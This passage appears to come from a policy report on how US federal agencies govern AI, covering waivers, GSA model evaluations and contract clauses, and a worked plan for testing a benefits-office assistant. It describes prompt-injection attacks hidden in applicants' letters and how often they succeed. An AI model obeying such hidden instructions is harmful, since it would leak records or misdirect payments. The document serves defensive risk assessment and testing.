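The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency normally also publishes a summary. FedScoop found few waivers in April. One excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review.

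*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer the broader power to waive any requirement in its new directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. However, the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification still formally applies to high-impact systems.

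Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable. The number of users is a poor measure of a pilot's size when the risk is prompt injection, because an assistant that can open every case file puts as many records at risk with five users as with 500.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. Homeland Security and the Justice Department were among the agencies that had published no update.

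### USAi and the government's contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, runs USAi, a free platform where agencies can try out models from several companies. GSA calls it an "evaluation suite." According to FedScoop, a model goes through three evaluations before agencies can test it there: a check for unsafe output such as hate speech, a measure of how well it answers questions, and red-teaming.

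GSA appears not to have published the models' red-teaming results or a pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks. An agency that finds a model on USAi therefore knows that GSA attacked it, but not how often the attacks worked. In March 2026 GSA announced, again without setting a pass mark, that CAISI would supply tools and methods for its evaluations. They also plan to test models in real federal workflows and write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The workflow tests should be the most useful for prompt injection, because a hidden instruction's effect depends on the software around the model.

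The General Services Administration has created a process for approving models by "family", according to FedScoop. This saves work, but models in the same family can differ greatly. In Franco's tests, persuasion attacks worked far more often against Claude Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. A change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, can also alter its behaviour. FedScoop reports that someone had apparently added a line to the system prompt of xAI's Grok telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. An approval should therefore name the exact version and settings that the agency tested.

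In October 2026 GSA introduced a contract clause that gives agencies some control after they buy a model. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported that the government may run automated tests of the model for safety and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. The vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safeguards. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause covers agents as well as chatbots and overrides conflicting terms of service. The override could help an agency whose vendor normally forbids customers to attack the model's safeguards.

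The seven-day rule has an important gap, because people can find new jailbreaks after release without any change by the vendor. If a researcher finds a new way past an old filter, the vendor could argue that it has nothing to report because the filter hasn't changed. An agency that wants to hear about new jailbreaks should ask for that explicitly. It should also check its older contracts, since the clause applies to them only if the contracting officer adds it.

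### Red-teaming at the Defense Department

The Defense Department announced in January 2025 that more than 200 of its own clinicians and health analysts had red-teamed three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. Participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, which the department planned to use to build benchmarks for evaluating future products.

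Clinicians can recognise a dangerous summary that a security expert would miss. But evaluators can't compare 800 findings with a pass mark unless they also know the number of attempts. Clinicians are also a poor substitute for skilled attackers, so specialists need to attack the model too.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's newer purchasing guidance, an October memo to acquisition leaders, supports Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". These directives concern the answers a model gives an honest user, so a model could satisfy them and still obey a hidden instruction in a medical record. Outsiders will find it harder to see which uses the department considers high-impact, because OMB exempts the department from publishing an inventory.

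### One attack success rate, three levels of risk

Inside an agency, hostile documents are a bigger worry than known staff. An assessor can learn little from the attack success rate without knowing what the model is connected to.

In an example with invented numbers, an office receives 100,000 letters a year from people applying for benefits. One letter in 1,000 hides an instruction for any AI system that reads it, and the office's AI assistant follows 2 percent of these instructions. It therefore follows two of the 100 hostile instructions in an average year, but the harm depends on what the assistant can do.

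| What the assistant can do | Harm from a successful attack | Expected result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Draft summaries, which caseworkers check against the letters, catching nine false ones in ten | Occasionally a wrong payment | 0.2 wrong payments |
| Draft summaries that nobody checks | A wrong payment | 2 wrong payments |
| Open any case file and send email | A leak of up to 200,000 people's records | Up to 2 leaks |

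Most officials could accept the first version, but none should accept the third. The office would need an attack success rate of 0.1 percent to limit the third version to one leak in ten years. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to make about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, according to the formula for a count of zero. The office could instead remove the assistant's ability to send email and open other files, which would block this route however the attack is worded.

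Attackers also copy what works, but the averages are calculated as if each one acted alone. A dishonest adviser who fills in applications for many people could put the same successful instruction in 500 letters. Caseworkers who catch nine in ten false summaries would catch about 450 and surely notice the pattern. If nobody checked the assistant's work, it could pass all 500.

But human checking may be hard to sustain. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who thinks the department no longer has the staff for it. If overworked caseworkers caught only half of the false summaries, the first version would produce one wrong payment a year instead of 0.2, and tests of the model would not show the increase.

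### Approving the benefits-office assistant

Suppose the office chooses the first version. The approval permits the assistant to summarise letters and draft replies. The assistant may open only the file the caseworker is working on, and it may not decide eligibility, approve payments or send anything.

The office should treat such an assistant as high-impact because benefit decisions are on OMB's list. Having a caseworker make every decision doesn't change this. The assistant saves time only if caseworkers read less of each letter, and the less they read, the more the summary becomes a principal basis for the decision.

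The most likely attacker is an applicant who wants money, or an adviser who submits applications for a fee. If an adviser hid text in the application, the applicant may not know about it, so the office shouldn't automatically reject the application or accuse the applicant of fraud. Employees are a smaller threat, but one might use the assistant to look up a neighbour. A foreign intelligence service might also want the records, which is another reason not to give the assistant access to other files.

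Testers create fictional applicants and send their letters through the same scanner, filters and case software that the office will use. The official who accepts the risk sets the limits before seeing any results:

| Test | Required result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make the assistant open other files, change records or send messages | The surrounding software blocks them all | These limits don't depend on what the model writes |
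| 300 letters with hidden instructions | The assistant obeys none | It obeys less than 1 percent of similar instructions |
| 100 false summaries mixed into caseworkers' normal work | Caseworkers miss at most four | They miss less than 10 percent |
| 600 honest letters with unusual wording | The filter holds back none | It holds back less than 0.5 percent of similar letters |

The percentages are upper limits at 95 percent confidence, assuming independent attempts. If the rates for the assistant and the caseworkers were exactly at these limits, 100 hostile letters a year would lead to about 0.1 wrong payments.

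The test includes honest letters because people who write to a benefits office often give it instructions. A letter that says "please ignore my last letter, I had the dates wrong" could easily set off a filter for prompt injection, and the delayed payment can harm someone who needs the money for rent.

A fixed set of 300 letters doesn't test the model against an attacker who adapts, so the office should also hire specialists to attack it for about 30 hours at least once. The only high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's January test took about that long. If the specialists find an instruction that works reliably, the office should fix the weakness before approving the model, even if the average success rate is below 1 percent.

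To help caseworkers check its summary without reading the whole letter, the assistant could quote the passage that supports each statement. But quotations don't reveal what a summary leaves out. A hidden instruction might tell the assistant not to mention the applicant's second income, and every statement in the summary could still be accurate. For large payments, caseworkers should read the full letter.

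Finally, a reviewer from another part of the agency comments on the results, and the head of the benefits programme signs.

### Keeping the approval valid

Once the assistant is in use, the office reviews its logs. If a detector flags 0.1 percent of honest letters and 90 percent of hostile ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones in a year. One person could easily handle this, since it amounts to fewer than four alarms a week. Nearly half the alarms would be real, compared with only one in eleven on the public service with a million conversations. The task is much easier here because the total volume is far smaller and hostile letters are assumed to be ten times as common.

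The office also has an advantage over most AI companies, because it can keep the applicants' letters. When someone publishes a new injection technique, the office can search old letters for it and reopen the affected cases.

To investigate jailbreaks found after an AI assistant is released, an agency needs its own rule for how long to keep prompts, answers and records of the assistant's actions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create federal records. A summary that the agency relies on for a decision may be a federal record, but agencies can destroy some "transitory" records as soon as they no longer need them. An agency that followed only this guidance might delete the evidence of an attack before anyone looked for it. The agency also has to follow OMB's separate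 rules on cybersecurity logs, which were replaced in 2026, according to CyberScoop.

Caseworkers can report suspicious summaries too. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to set up a way for staff to report biased output from language models. The office could use the same channel for suspected prompt injections, so staff wouldn't have to work out what kind of fault they had seen.

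The office re-tests the whole system as often as a careful developer would, and after the same kinds of change. It also re-tests when the vendor warns of weaker safeguards, when caseworkers or log reviewers find a successful attack, and when the assistant gets a new type of document or a new task.

A model needs a new approval as well as a re-test before it is used for a new task. Bowman warns that agencies that share AI tools may reuse a model for a purpose that its original review did not cover. If the fraud department used the benefits office's assistant to decide whom to investigate, a hidden instruction could divert an investigation as well as a payment, and the benefits office's tests would not have measured the risk to investigations.

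The office needs a fallback because it could lose the model at any time. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, its users went without it for 12 weekdays. Suppose a caseworker needs 6 minutes per letter with the assistant and 15 without it. The office receives about 400 letters each working day and has just enough staff to process them with the assistant, which takes 40 hours of work. Without it, the same staff could process only 160 letters a day, and after 12 working days about 2,900 letters would be waiting.

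The office could train temporary staff or approve a second model in advance. The second model has to pass the same tests, or an outage would force the office to choose between a backlog and an untested assistant. It should also come from a different company, since the June order covered both of Anthropic's newest models. The contract offers limited compensation. Will reports that if the government ends the contract for cause, GSA's clause caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model at 25 percent of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

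During an outage, the office should put urgent cases first, such as those of applicants about to lose their homes. It can't use the assistant to identify these cases, so the case software should record urgency separately from the summaries.
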